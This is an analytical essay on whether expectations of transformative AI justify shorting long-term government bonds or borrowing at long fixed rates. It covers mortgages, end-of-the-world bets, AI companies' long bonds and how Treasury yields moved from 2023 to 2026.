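With G = $33, c = $1.23, w = 5% and h = 7%, the short is worth $3.50 to her. Jakob's argument amounts to setting w to zero, which turns this into a loss of almost $18. A higher h reduces the profit but can't turn it into a loss, because the transition also ends her payments. She therefore breaks even when w, the chance of a jump, is 3.7% a year, whatever h is. If she includes the cost of ordinary fluctuations, she needs w to be about 9% to break even.

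Jakob also assumes that money loses its value overnight, but growth of 30% a year takes much longer to have that effect. The table shows the value of an extra dollar after a period of such growth, relative to one at the start.

| Years of 30% growth | Value if σ = 1 | Value if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 cents | 59 cents |
| 3 | 46 cents | 21 cents |
| 5 | 27 cents | 7 cents |
| 10 | 7 cents | 0.5 cents |

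If growth jumped to 30% without warning but bond markets stayed open, yields would rise within days, and the short seller would collect her profit while a dollar was still worth almost as much as before. She could then spend the money or lend it at the new, higher rate. Sudden abundance ruins the bet only if AI produces roughly a decade's worth of explosive growth before she can close her position, which is far more abrupt than the transition in the essay's model.

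She would do better if growth accelerated gradually. Suppose it is 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. By the end, consumption has risen by 39%, and a dollar is still worth as much to her as 72 cents was at the start. Investors could have pushed yields up without any foresight, because the acceleration would have been visible in the economic statistics.

Halperin and colleagues replied that objections of this kind would rule out betting against any wrong price, because every trader who does so needs others to agree eventually. Jakob answered that other short positions have a mechanism that corrects the price. For example, an investor who shorts a fraudulent company gets paid when it runs out of cash, even if its shareholders believed in it to the end. Faster growth could correct bond prices in a similar way, but sudden extinction could not.

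### When money keeps its value

Jakob doesn't believe that money would become worthless. The post assumes this because the case for high interest rates relies on extra money becoming much less valuable. Defenders of the short therefore face a dilemma. If extra money will be worth much less after the transition, so will any profit that arrives then. If a dollar will still be valuable, people have less reason to stop saving now, so yields should rise less.

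The dilemma is sharpest if people care only about relative consumption, a case Chow and colleagues concede. If growth then enriched everyone equally, the short seller's money would keep its value, but yields wouldn't rise, so she wouldn't profit.

New goods could have a milder effect of the same kind. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that extra money has still become less valuable to people as they've grown richer, but that new goods have slowed this decline. If that continues, a dollar after ten years of explosive growth will be worth more than one-fourteenth of what it is today, and yields will rise by less than the simple Ramsey rule predicts.

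The dilemma is less serious for an investor whose fortunes differ from those of the people who set bond prices. If the owners of AI companies expect to become enormously rich and borrow against their future wealth, yields rise. A programmer who expects to lose her job could then short bonds and collect when she most needs the money. But this works only if the owners' borrowing raises yields more than extra saving by workers who fear losing their jobs lowers them. In Chen's model, the extra saving has the larger effect, so the programmer's short loses money.

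Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes another way for yields to rise while wealth stays valuable. In the model, AI replaces human workers, and their wages go to the owners of AI systems. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer than another when the technology arrives gets 10% more of the AI labour. Households therefore compete to own as much capital as possible before the transition. Buying a bond gives up part of that advantage, so lenders demand more interest. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A short seller in this model could profit and buy capital before the transition.

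In Maresca's 2026 model, described in Marginal Revolution, yields instead fall slightly at every maturity, even under aggressive assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%. A short on government bonds would lose money even though everyone saw the transition coming, so the $27 profit for a gradual, foreseen transition is not guaranteed.

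### Property rights, galaxies and altruism

The AI researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Jakob, wrote that investors who expect transformative AI soon often give weight to futures in which property rights survive. He argued that governments have a reason to protect those rights, because a coalition of governments trying to build advanced AI needs chips and skilled people and so benefits from credibly promising to pay suppliers afterwards. This argument applies more strongly to a company that supplied chips than to an investor who only won a bet on interest rates. But a government that respected property in general would probably let the investor keep her winnings too.

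Maresca added that even the very rich may want more. Someone with a quadrillion dollars might be able to afford a galaxy when a trillionaire couldn't, and wealth also brings prestige and political influence. With logarithmic utility, going from a trillion dollars to a quadrillion is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $1 million. But an unlevered bond short can earn at most $100 on each $100 of bonds, so it is a poor way to build a fortune that large. Jakob also considered profits on that scale very implausible.

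Altruists might value money most during the transition itself. A reader of the essay by Halperin and colleagues suggested that people worried about AI risk could hold a short position in case a competent organisation suddenly needed $100 billion. Suppose a donor values money in the last two years before a possible extinction three times as highly as money today, because it might help prevent the disaster. In the worked example, her $33 gain in that case would be worth $99 instead of $13. Even at a probability of 3.75%, the expected loss of 44 cents would become a gain of about $2.80.

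That reader was also sceptical of the idea. If only a week remained, even $100 billion could achieve little, because any operation large enough to help would take longer to set up. With a month, widespread alarm among investors might matter more than the money, since it could lead politicians to act. The donor's short is therefore useful only if markets react early enough for her to hire people and start projects. Spending on safety research now avoids that problem, although a donor who believes the best opportunities will come later has a reason to wait.

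### Sudden takeoff and late awakening

Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They discussed "foom", slang for a takeoff in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it almost overnight. If such an AI were unaligned, it could kill everyone before markets corrected. But they argued that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason must both expect a very fast takeoff and seriously doubt how well markets process information.

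They also pointed out that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect where yields should be today, as long as consumption will be very high within the life of the bond. That is correct under the Ramsey rule, but a short seller doesn't profit until yields actually rise.

The worked example shows that their condition for refusing the bet is too strict. An investor who sees an even chance of transformative AI, and an even chance that markets would foresee it, expects a small loss. She therefore has reason to refuse the bet without being convinced that takeoff will be sudden or that markets will fail to foresee it. The AI doesn't have to be unaligned either, since sudden abundance also destroys the value of her winnings.

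The condition is more reasonable for people who are very confident in short timelines, who were the main audience for the essay's advice. Someone who is 80% sure of transformative AI within ten years can refuse the bet because of carry alone only if she thinks the chance that markets will foresee it is below 16%. Including ordinary fluctuations in yields raises that threshold to 68%, so she can refuse without a particularly low opinion of markets.

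Another objection doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. A reader of the essay by Halperin and colleagues suggested that transformative AI might be ten years away but that the world might recognise this only one to three years in advance. If yields rise two years before a transition to abundance, the short seller can still use her profit, but eight years of carry reduce it from $33 to $23. If the transition instead leads to extinction, and she is sure that it will, the $33 is worth only $13 to her, which leaves her about $3 ahead after carry.

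A second reader found it hard to believe that traders would notice so late, since they would have to miss what was happening while "the artists are storming parliament, the accountants are on the dole". Joel Becker similarly argued under Jakob's post that someone who expects transformative AI should expect other people to work it out too, and that she can help them by publicising her reasons after placing the bet. This reply is persuasive if AI replaces many workers before it transforms the economy, but weaker if the decisive progress happens inside a few laboratories.

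Even if investors start paying attention to AI, yields might not rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI model releases, and that the fall lasted for weeks and extended to TIPS and corporate bonds. Investors were presumably paying attention to AI at those times, and a short seller would have lost money.

### Whether anyone pays

A short seller also needs someone able and willing to pay her. In normal markets, daily margin payments limit this risk, because the losing side never owes her more than the latest move in prices. But if yields rise by three percentage points in a day, the losing side owes her $33 on each $100 of bonds at once. Banks, insurers and pension funds would lose about a third of the value of their 30-year bonds at the same time. If her profit had instead built up over several months, she would already have most of the cash.

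Markets might also close. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading shares for more than four months after the First World War broke out in 1914. If bond and futures markets closed for that long during a rapid AI transition, a short seller might not be able to collect until money had lost most of its value. Exchanges can cancel trades too. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades after the price more than doubled within hours, and English courts later upheld the decision.

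Someone who is short government bonds probably also keeps much of her own money in government debt. She lends the proceeds of a short sale against Treasury bonds, clearing houses hold Treasury securities as margin, and inverse funds keep cash in short-term instruments. If the Treasury missed payments on all its debt, bond prices would fall and she could gain on the short, but she could also lose access to the money that secured it. Default is more likely if yields rise because of extinction risk than if they rise because of growth, since faster growth would also raise tax revenue.

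Finally, a government could take her winnings. In 1933, the United States ordered its residents to hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and the next year it raised the official price to $35. Americans who had bought gold expecting a devaluation were right, but those who obeyed the order didn't get the profit. Marcel D, another commenter under Jakob's post, asked why a company or government with total control of the future would trade with people when it could take what they owned.

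A short seller can reduce these risks by taking profits in stages as yields rise, although she gives up some of the gain if yields keep rising. Someone who borrows at a long fixed rate has the money from the start.

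## Borrowing at long fixed rates and using the money now

Unlike a short seller, a borrower can gain even if yields never move, because her repayments come due when she values money less or when nobody is alive to collect them. Chow and colleagues point out that an overnight takeoff, which can ruin the short, doesn't weaken the case for borrowing.

### The break-even interest rate

In their extreme example, a person sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at a real interest rate of zero, she repays it only if humanity survives, so her expected repayment is $5. She stops wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%, because she would then repay $20 if humanity survives, and her expected repayment would equal the $10 she borrowed.

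The same reasoning works for any yearly chance of extinction, q. A dollar borrowed for one year costs 1 + r with probability 1 − q, so she breaks even when

(1 − q)(1 + r) = 1, which gives r = q / (1 − q)

A 1% yearly chance of escaping the debt gives a break-even real rate of 1.0%, a 5% chance gives 5.3% and a 25% chance gives 33%. If the risk is the same every year, the length of the loan doesn't change the break-even rate, because the debt and the chance of escaping it compound together. A long fixed term is still valuable, because someone who borrows for one year at a time may have to renew the loan after lenders have become frightened too.

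People also have ordinary reasons to prefer money now or later. Let d be the interest rate at which she would neither borrow nor lend if AI weren't a concern. She then breaks even when

(1 − q)(1 + r) = 1 + d

Here q can stand for the yearly chance of any event after which repayments cost her nothing.

Someone with money in the bank can act on the same belief by spending her savings, which is cheaper than borrowing if her cash earns 4% and a loan costs 7%. Borrowing is mainly useful to people whose wealth is in a form that is hard to spend, such as the house they live in or a salary they haven't earned yet.

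### A 30-year mortgage

For most American households, the cheapest long-term loan is a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage. The average rate was 7.21% on 3 December 2026, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). Carl Shulman wrote in 2023 that investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were attracted to cheap 30-year mortgages.

Suppose a buyer has $500,000 and wants a $500,000 house. If she pays $100,000 and borrows the rest, she keeps $400,000 to use as she likes. She owes $2,718 a month for 30 years, or $978,000 in total.

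Her lender can't make a margin call, so she keeps the loan as long as she pays on time, even if house prices or interest rates fall. If rates fall, she can also usually refinance, replacing the loan with a new one at a lower rate. Mortgage rates peaked at 7.79% in October 2023, about when long Treasury yields did, and briefly fell to 5.98% in early 2026. Someone who borrowed $400,000 at the peak could have refinanced then and cut her payments by roughly $480 a month, for several thousand dollars in fees. An investor who instead shorted 30-year bonds at their peak yield was down 19% by the end of 2023.

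The borrower pays for this protection through a higher interest rate. The ten-year Treasury yield, which lenders use as a guide, was 5.10% on 3 December, so the mortgage rate was 2.1 percentage points higher, a difference of about $8,400 a year on $400,000. That gap covers the lender's expenses, the risk of default and the borrower's right to refinance, and it can change quickly. ABC News' *Average US 30-year mortgage rate eases to 7.21%* (2026) reports the same mortgage rate on 25 November but a ten-year yield of 4.81%, a gap of 2.4 points.

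Suppose that, AI aside, she would accept a return of 5.234%, the yield on 30-year Treasuries in late November. Allowing for compounding within the year, that yield is 5.30% and the mortgage rate is 7.45%. She breaks even when q = 1 − 1.0530/1.0745, or 2.0% a year. The table applies the same calculation to the forecasts used in the 2023 essay.

| Forecast | Average yearly chance | What the payments cost her, in today's dollars | Gain or loss on $400,000 |
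|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0% | $496,000 | −$96,000 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | $440,000 | −$40,000 |
| Cotra timelines | 3% | $362,000 | $38,000 |
| Ten-year timelines | 7% | $255,000 | $145,000 |
| Five-year timelines | 13% | $169,000 | $231,000 |

These figures are too favourable to borrowing, because they count every payment after the transition as free. Even with growth of 30% a year, the payments become trivial only gradually, and only if she shares in the growth. With the essay's 15% chance that transformative AI leads to extinction, five-year timelines imply an extinction risk of about 2% a year, just enough to break even. The mortgage therefore suits people who expect extinction or are confident they will share in the growth.

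She also has to qualify for the loan. A lender that limits debt payments to 43% of income, a common limit, would require her to earn at least $76,000 a year, and more once property tax and insurance are counted. Lenders may refuse an entrepreneur who has a valuable portfolio but no salary, while a programmer can borrow easily against a salary that might soon be lost to AI.

### What a mistaken borrower owes

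If she spends the $400,000 and nothing unusual happens, after ten years she will have paid $326,000 and still owe $345,000. With inflation at 2.5%, her payments over 30 years are worth about $690,000 in today's dollars. She will have had the use of the money, but she must live on less for decades because the forecast was wrong.

In her worst case, AI takes her job without making her rich, and she might then lose the house as well. In some states, including California, a lender who financed the purchase generally can't pursue her for any shortfall after taking the house, but she would still lose what she put into it. Falling prices would hurt her too, since her payments are fixed in dollars. If AI pushed inflation to zero for the whole period, she would repay the full $978,000 in today's purchasing power, unless she could refinance at a lower rate.

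If she invests the loan instead of spending it, she has to collect the profit while money is useful to her, as she would with the short. Her investment also has to earn more than the mortgage costs. If she keeps the money in cash at 4%, for example, she loses about $13,000 in the first year. Unlike with a leveraged brokerage account, a crash in AI stocks can't force her to sell as long as she can make the monthly payments from her salary.

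### Impatient philanthropy

Donors may have better uses for borrowed money than private spending. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to fund AI safety research, which they call "impatient philanthropy". The name reverses the economist Phil Trammell's "patient philanthropy", in which a donor who cares equally about all generations invests for a long time to give away more later. Chow and colleagues ask philanthropists only to plan with their own discount rate when it differs from the market's.

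A charity that borrows $1 million at a real rate of 4% and repays it after ten years gives up $1.48 million of later grants. If it sees a 3% chance each year that transformative AI will make those grants pointless, the expected sacrifice is $1.09 million, so the loan is worthwhile only if grants made now do at least 9% more good per dollar than later grants would. At a 7% yearly chance, the expected sacrifice is only $0.72 million.

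The calculation assumes that a dollar of grants will do about as much good in ten years as it does today. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that donors who wait will be able to buy far more effective work from AIs that fully substitute for human labour. If he is right, a donor with short timelines could still have good reason to save. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that donors should spend while people still have some power over events, and that grants made now create more opportunities to give over the next one to five years.

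Few charities could borrow much anyway. A charity that relies on yearly donations has almost nothing a lender could seize, and its donors can stop giving. A foundation with a large endowment can borrow, as the Ford Foundation did in June 2020 when it sold $1 billion of 30-year and 50-year bonds to increase its grants during the pandemic. But it had an endowment of roughly $14 billion and could have sold investments instead. Borrowing helps an impatient foundation mainly when most of its wealth is in something it can't easily sell, such as shares in a private company. Lenders usually lend only part of the value of such shares.

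A foundation that borrows because it expects the world to end also risks its reputation. If it then struggles to repay, it looks foolish and untrustworthy, and the reputations of other organisations worried about AI may suffer too. Lenders also have reason to be wary, since a borrower who expects to die before the loan is due has little incentive to set aside money to repay it.

### End-of-the-world bets as small loans

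Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. The forum post *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives, so the bet is a loan to the pessimist.

Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in January 2017. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if ordinary humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky has to repay the money even after a transition to abundance.

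The loan lasts 13 years, so its real interest rate solves

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200

which gives 5.5% a year. Caplan calculates the same figure and regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below it. Ignoring other reasons to prefer money now or later, Yudkowsky breaks even if he sees a 50% chance of losing the world to AI by 2030, equivalent to about 5.2% a year.

But the bet doesn't show how likely Yudkowsky thought that outcome was, because whether to borrow at 5.5% above inflation also depends on what other loans are available. Someone whose only alternative is a credit card might accept that rate even if he thought AI was harmless, while someone who could take out a mortgage, which then cost just over 4% before inflation, should have refused even if he was sure of doom. Yudkowsky said he made the bet because Caplan had never lost a public one, and he hoped to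 use that record to help save the world.

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has since borrowed at much higher rates. Vasco Grilo, who wanted more money for animal charities, describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* how he paid €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe twice that sum, adjusted for inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a smaller deal with Colbourn.

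| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives, before inflation | Term | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% |

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 elsewhere at roughly 11% a year and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks had turned him down because his rental income was small and irregular, even though he had substantial assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, but the rate was about 10% and might rise above 15%. He also wanted the publicity, which an ordinary loan wouldn't have brought.

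He had offered to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow account would have tied up the money, and an automated cryptocurrency contract would have needed far more collateral than the loan was worth. Another commenter pointed out that it makes no sense for someone who expects the world to end to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, because he would do better to give away €10,000 of his own and keep the rest. A secured bet therefore helps a pessimist only if he can offer collateral that he couldn't otherwise spend.

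### Why people don't plan only for doom

Caplan adds that he has never met anyone convinced of AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the years they have left. He thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But most people who worry about extinction aren't certain of it, and they would gain little from heavy borrowing.

The reader who imagined a person with $5 million and an even chance of the world ending in five years also calculated how much she would gain by changing her plans. Her best plan is to spend twice as much a year in the first five years as afterwards. The gain is equivalent to spending about 3% more in every year she is alive, and interest on a loan could easily wipe that out. If she were 90% sure of doom, her best plan would be to spend $526,000 a year for five years and $53,000 a year afterwards, and the gain would be equivalent to 77% more spending.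 Massive borrowing makes sense if she is 90% sure of doom, but not if the chance is even.

Another reader argued that it is a mistake to plan for doom at all. Card players sometimes talk about "playing to your outs", which means that a player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if it will come. Similarly, if nothing a person does matters once the world ends, she should plan for the futures in which it survives. The reader imagined a woman who could sell her $1.5 million holiday home for $1 million today and hand it over in two days, with an even chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. On paper, she expects to gain $250,000, because half the time she never gives up the house. But if she can't do anything useful with $1 million in one day, the sale gains her nothing if the Earth explodes and costs her $500,000 if it doesn't.

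The argument is convincing if the end is a day away but much weaker if it is ten years away, because ten good years are worth something even if nothing follows them. A donor might also use the money to make the end less likely. Still, the borrower has to repay the debt in exactly those futures where she has a long life ahead of her, so someone unsure of her forecast has good reason to keep the loan small enough to repay comfortably.

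### The very long bonds of AI companies

The largest long-term borrowers with a stake in AI are the companies that build it. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, some of which run for 40 years, and in November Alphabet, Google's parent, sold a 50-year dollar bond. By mid-August 2026 the big spenders on AI data centres had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026). Amazon sold at least $25 billion of these in July, according to Stanciuc's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026). Meta raised another $15 billion in November, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026).

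Alphabet has borrowed for the longest term. In February 2026 it raised almost $32 billion in three currencies in less than 24 hours, partly by selling the first 100-year bond from a technology company since the dot-com era (Bloomberg, *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI*, 2026). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the terms of Alphabet's longest bonds in *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) and *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026).

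| Amount | Due | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 2056 | 5.650% |
| $1.75 billion | 2066 | 5.750% |
| £1.25 billion | 2058 | 5.875% |
| £1 billion | 2126 | 6.125% |

In a May filing, Alphabet (2026) also listed 40-year notes at 4.599% as part of a sale in Japanese yen. In August it borrowed another $25 billion at higher yields and said it would sell bonds in the United States twice a year, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026).

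These companies have locked in long fixed rates and are using the money now, as the 2023 essay advised, but they may not share its reasoning. They are investing in data centres, which they presumably expect to earn more than the interest on the debt. They could expect that from a profitable but ordinary technology, without believing that growth will reach 30% a year. And a company that expected extinction would have little reason to build data centres that take years to pay for themselves.

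The mix of maturities also suggests ordinary financial planning. Bonds of 30 years or more made up only 29% of Alphabet's $20 billion sale. The company borrowed $2.5 billion for three years at 3.7%, and will have to repay or refinance it in 2029. If its managers had been sure that interest rates were about to rise sharply, they would have had reason to borrow far more at the longest maturities.

Even the 100-year bond is weak evidence of what Alphabet expects in 2126. At an interest rate of 6.125%, the final repayment accounts for about 0.3% of the bond's initial value, and the interest due in the first 30 years accounts for 83%. Demand from lenders helps explain the long term. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* reports that pension funds and insurers are the main buyers of such debt, because they have promised payments far into the future. The 100-year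 bond was the most popular part of a sterling sale that attracted £30 billion of bids.

Alphabet has nevertheless profited on paper from borrowing early. In July 2026 the bond fell to about 90 pence per pound of face value, according to 钛媒体's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成*, so Alphabet could have bought back £1 billion of debt for roughly £900 million. Government bond yields had risen, but investors had also become more worried about how much debt AI companies were issuing. Only the rise in government yields would have helped someone who was short Treasuries or British government bonds.

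AI companies are also raising money by selling shares. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November from its stock market debut and a private share sale, and Amazon then sold $13 billion of bonds that investors can convert into shares, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮* (2026). A company certain that explosive growth was near, and that it would capture much of it, would rather borrow at 6% than give new shareholders part of its future profits. But lenders limit how much they lend to a company with uncertain earnings, so even a company with this belief might have to sell shares.

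## How long-term yields have moved since 2023 and what the short has earned

An investor who shorted 30-year Treasury bonds in January 2023, when *AGI and the EMH* appeared, has made money. Long-term yields have since risen almost two percentage points, in both nominal and real terms. But AI probably explains only a small part of that rise, and yields have fallen more often than they have risen around the release of major new AI models.

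### Two jumps in four years

On 12 January 2023, two days after the essay appeared, the US Treasury sold 30-year bonds at a yield of 3.585% (US Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2023). Late in New York trading on 3 December 2026, 30-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.415% and 30-year TIPS yielded 3.310% (Yicai, *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落*, 2026).

The table adds the January auctions in between, with figures from the US Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2024) and Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2025 and 2026). The January real yields are monthly averages from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

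| Date | Nominal 30-year yield | Real 30-year yield | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3.59% | 1.42% | 2.2 points |
| January 2024 | 4.23% | 2.02% | 2.2 points |
| January 2025 | 4.91% | 2.50% | 2.4 points |
| January 2026 | 4.83% | 2.59% | 2.2 points |
| 3 December 2026 | 5.42% | 3.31% | 2.1 points |

Nominal yields rose mainly in two jumps. The first ended at about 5.1% in October 2023. By 27 February 2026 the yield was down to 4.632%, its low for the year. It then climbed again, and its monthly average rose from 4.95% in June to 5.47% in October, according to FRED. It reached 5.69% around the start of October, and its highest afternoon reading was 5.664% on 5 October, according to Morningstar. On 4 December it fell to 5.386% during trading, after a report that the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of 92,000 (InfoQuest, *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง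 หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย*, 2026).

The gap between nominal and real yields, which is roughly the inflation investors expect, has barely changed, so almost all of the rise was in real yields, which are the ones relevant to the argument about AI. The real yield is now higher than any monthly average from February 2010 to May 2026. But it has risen by less than two percentage points since the essay appeared, and the essay's profit estimates are based on a rise of three.

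### What one short bond earned

Suppose an investor shorted $100 of face value of the bond sold on 12 January 2023, which matures in November 2052 and pays $4 a year. She received $107.56 plus $0.70 of interest accrued since the last coupon.

The calculation below assumes that her cash earned an average of 4.5% a year. This rough figure is plausible because a 44-day bill that the US Treasury sold a week later paid 4.613%, and in early 2024 three-month bills yielded 5.45% while 30-year bonds yielded 4.38%, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Interest Rate Statistics*. The calculation also assumes that the bond now yields 5.415%, the same as the newest 30-year bond, and it ignores any fee for borrowing the bond.

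| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received for the bond in January 2023 | $108.25 |
| Interest earned on her cash | $18.82 |
| Eight half-yearly coupons paid to the bond's owner | −$16.00 |
| Cost of buying the bond back on 3 December 2026 | −$80.60 |
| Profit | $30.47 |

Her profit was about 28% of the price she sold the bond for. If her cash had earned half a percentage point more or less each year, the profit would have changed by about $2.

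Almost all of this profit came from the fall in the bond's price. Over the whole period, the interest she earned on her cash also exceeded the coupons she paid by nearly $3. She was lucky to start when short-term rates were above long-term ones. If her cash had earned 2%, she would have received about $8 in interest and made only about $20 in total.

Much of her profit came late. She was ahead by about $20 at the end of February 2026 and about $33 by 5 October. Her profit also depended on when she started. For each $100 of bonds sold, a short opened at the January 2024 auction had made about $17 by December 2026, one from January 2025 about $6, and one from January 2026 about $8.

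A short on TIPS would have done slightly better before fees. The Treasury sold 30-year TIPS in February 2023 at a real yield of 1.55%, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS auction gets a real yield of 1.55%* (2023). At a real yield of 3.31%, such a bond is worth about 31% less, before its inflation adjustment. If inflation averaged 3% a year and cash earned 4.5%, the short made about $34 on each $100. A small investor who paid a borrowing fee of 4% a year would have lost about $13 of that. This was the lower of the fees that one reader of the essay reported for shares of LTPZ.

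These profits are respectable, but too small to show that the investor understood something the market had missed. If long bonds have a volatility of 15%, a short with no expected profit will still do this well over almost four years about one time in five.

### The inverse funds

Someone who bought an inverse fund also gained, and interest again helped. Such a fund earns interest on its investors' money and, through its swaps, on the proceeds of its short position. With a cash rate of r and a yearly fee of f, the earlier formula for a fund with daily multiple L becomes

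V_T/V_0 ≈ (P_T/P_0)^L · exp(½(L − L²)σ²T + (1 − L)rT − fT)

The factor (1 − L) means that TBF earns interest on twice its assets, TBT on three times and TTT on four times.

ProShares reports that TBF returned 8.97% a year over the three years to March 2026, while its index lost 2.59% a year. With cash at 4.5%, volatility of 15% and the fund's 0.95% fee, the formula gives 8.6% a year, which is close enough for an estimate. The index's fall alone would have earned TBF less than 3% a year, and most of the rest was interest.

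The next table applies the formula to the period from January 2023 to 3 December 2026. It assumes that the index lost 11%, as the bond in the example did with its coupons reinvested. The first two rows are for comparison. In the second row, the short seller holds $100 of her own money in cash for each $100 of bonds she shorts.

| Position | Gain at 15% volatility | Gain at 17% volatility |
|---|---|---|
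| Cash only | 19% | 19% |
| One bond sold short, plus cash | 47% | 47% |
| TBF (−1×) | 40% | 36% |
| TBT (−2×) | 57% | 46% |
| TTT (−3×) | 61% | 39% |

TTT took three times TBF's exposure but earned about one and a half times as much, or about the same as TBF if volatility was slightly higher. Even TTT's gain was small compared with the return on AI stocks.

TTT did much better over the few months when yields were climbing steadily, gaining 26% in eleven weeks, from $70.52 on 17 July 2026 (Pensions & Investments, *TTT*) to $89.03 on 2 October (ProShares). But the gains weren't secure, and by 23 November even the unleveraged TBF was 6% below its highest price of the previous year (Stock Analysis, *Proshares Short 20+ Year Treasury (TBF)*).

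These funds have performed very badly over longer periods. An investor who put $10,000 into TBT in May 2008 had $1,644 left at the end of August 2026, including dividends, according to Total Real Returns.

### What pushed yields up

A short seller keeps her profit whatever made yields rise. But if the cause was large government deficits, her profit is not evidence that the argument about AI was right.

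Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and regard inflation and government deficits as the main causes, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think about 70% of AI's effect comes from expectations of higher productivity and about 25% from borrowing by AI companies.

If the same shares applied to the whole rise since January 2023, AI would account for about $5 of the investor's $30 profit. Less than $4 of that would come from hopes about productivity, the part that fits the Ramsey rule. Those hopes would have raised yields by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the essay's model, that increase corresponds to about a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043. If AI had caused the entire rise, the chance would be about 30%. Even the lower figure may be too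 high, because investors can expect AI to raise productivity without expecting it to transform the economy.

Some investors attribute more of the rise in yields to AI. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks an expected productivity boom may be part of the explanation, along with inflation and government debt (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). ING's strategists note that the ten-year real yield reached 4% during the dot-com boom, compared with about 2.9% in October 2026, although they think the case for higher productivity is arguably stronger now.

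Halperin, by contrast, thinks monetary policy is probably the main reason real yields have risen since the pandemic. This is consistent with the nearly constant gap between nominal and real yields. If investors expect the Fed to keep short-term rates high until inflation is under control, real yields rise even though expected inflation over 30 years doesn't.

In *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, the bond manager PIMCO looked at a shorter period, from 27 February to 27 May 2026, when the ten-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points. Using a model by Christensen and Rudebusch, PIMCO attributed 0.38 points to higher expected short-term rates and the remaining 0.13 to the term premium. Heavy borrowing by AI companies should mainly raise the term premium, so such borrowing was probably not the main cause of the rise. Hopes about AI could still have contributed, because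 investors who expect AI to raise the natural rate also expect higher short-term rates.

Borrowing by AI companies does seem to raise long-term yields slightly. Economists at AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, studied 14 bond sales by large American technology companies between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on days when companies announced these sales than on other days. Real yields accounted for most of the difference. Five of these companies borrowed about $160 billion in dollar-denominated debt in the first nine months of 2026, equal to a fifth of what the Treasury raised by selling bonds of ten years or more.

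The effect could be larger than the study suggests, since investors often expect a big bond sale before the company announces it. But it could also fade over the following days. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives another reason to expect a limited effect: as investors demand a larger premium to lend to AI companies, the companies' bonds become less like Treasuries and compete with them less directly.

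In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks argues that government deficits matter far more. He says American companies are borrowing far less, relative to their saving, than they did in the technology boom around 2000, while the government's borrowing is large by historical standards. He also suspects the government of trying to hold yields down, because in August the Treasury announced larger purchases of its own long-term bonds than investors had expected. US yields continued to rise until October. Short sellers in Japan faced much larger official buying.

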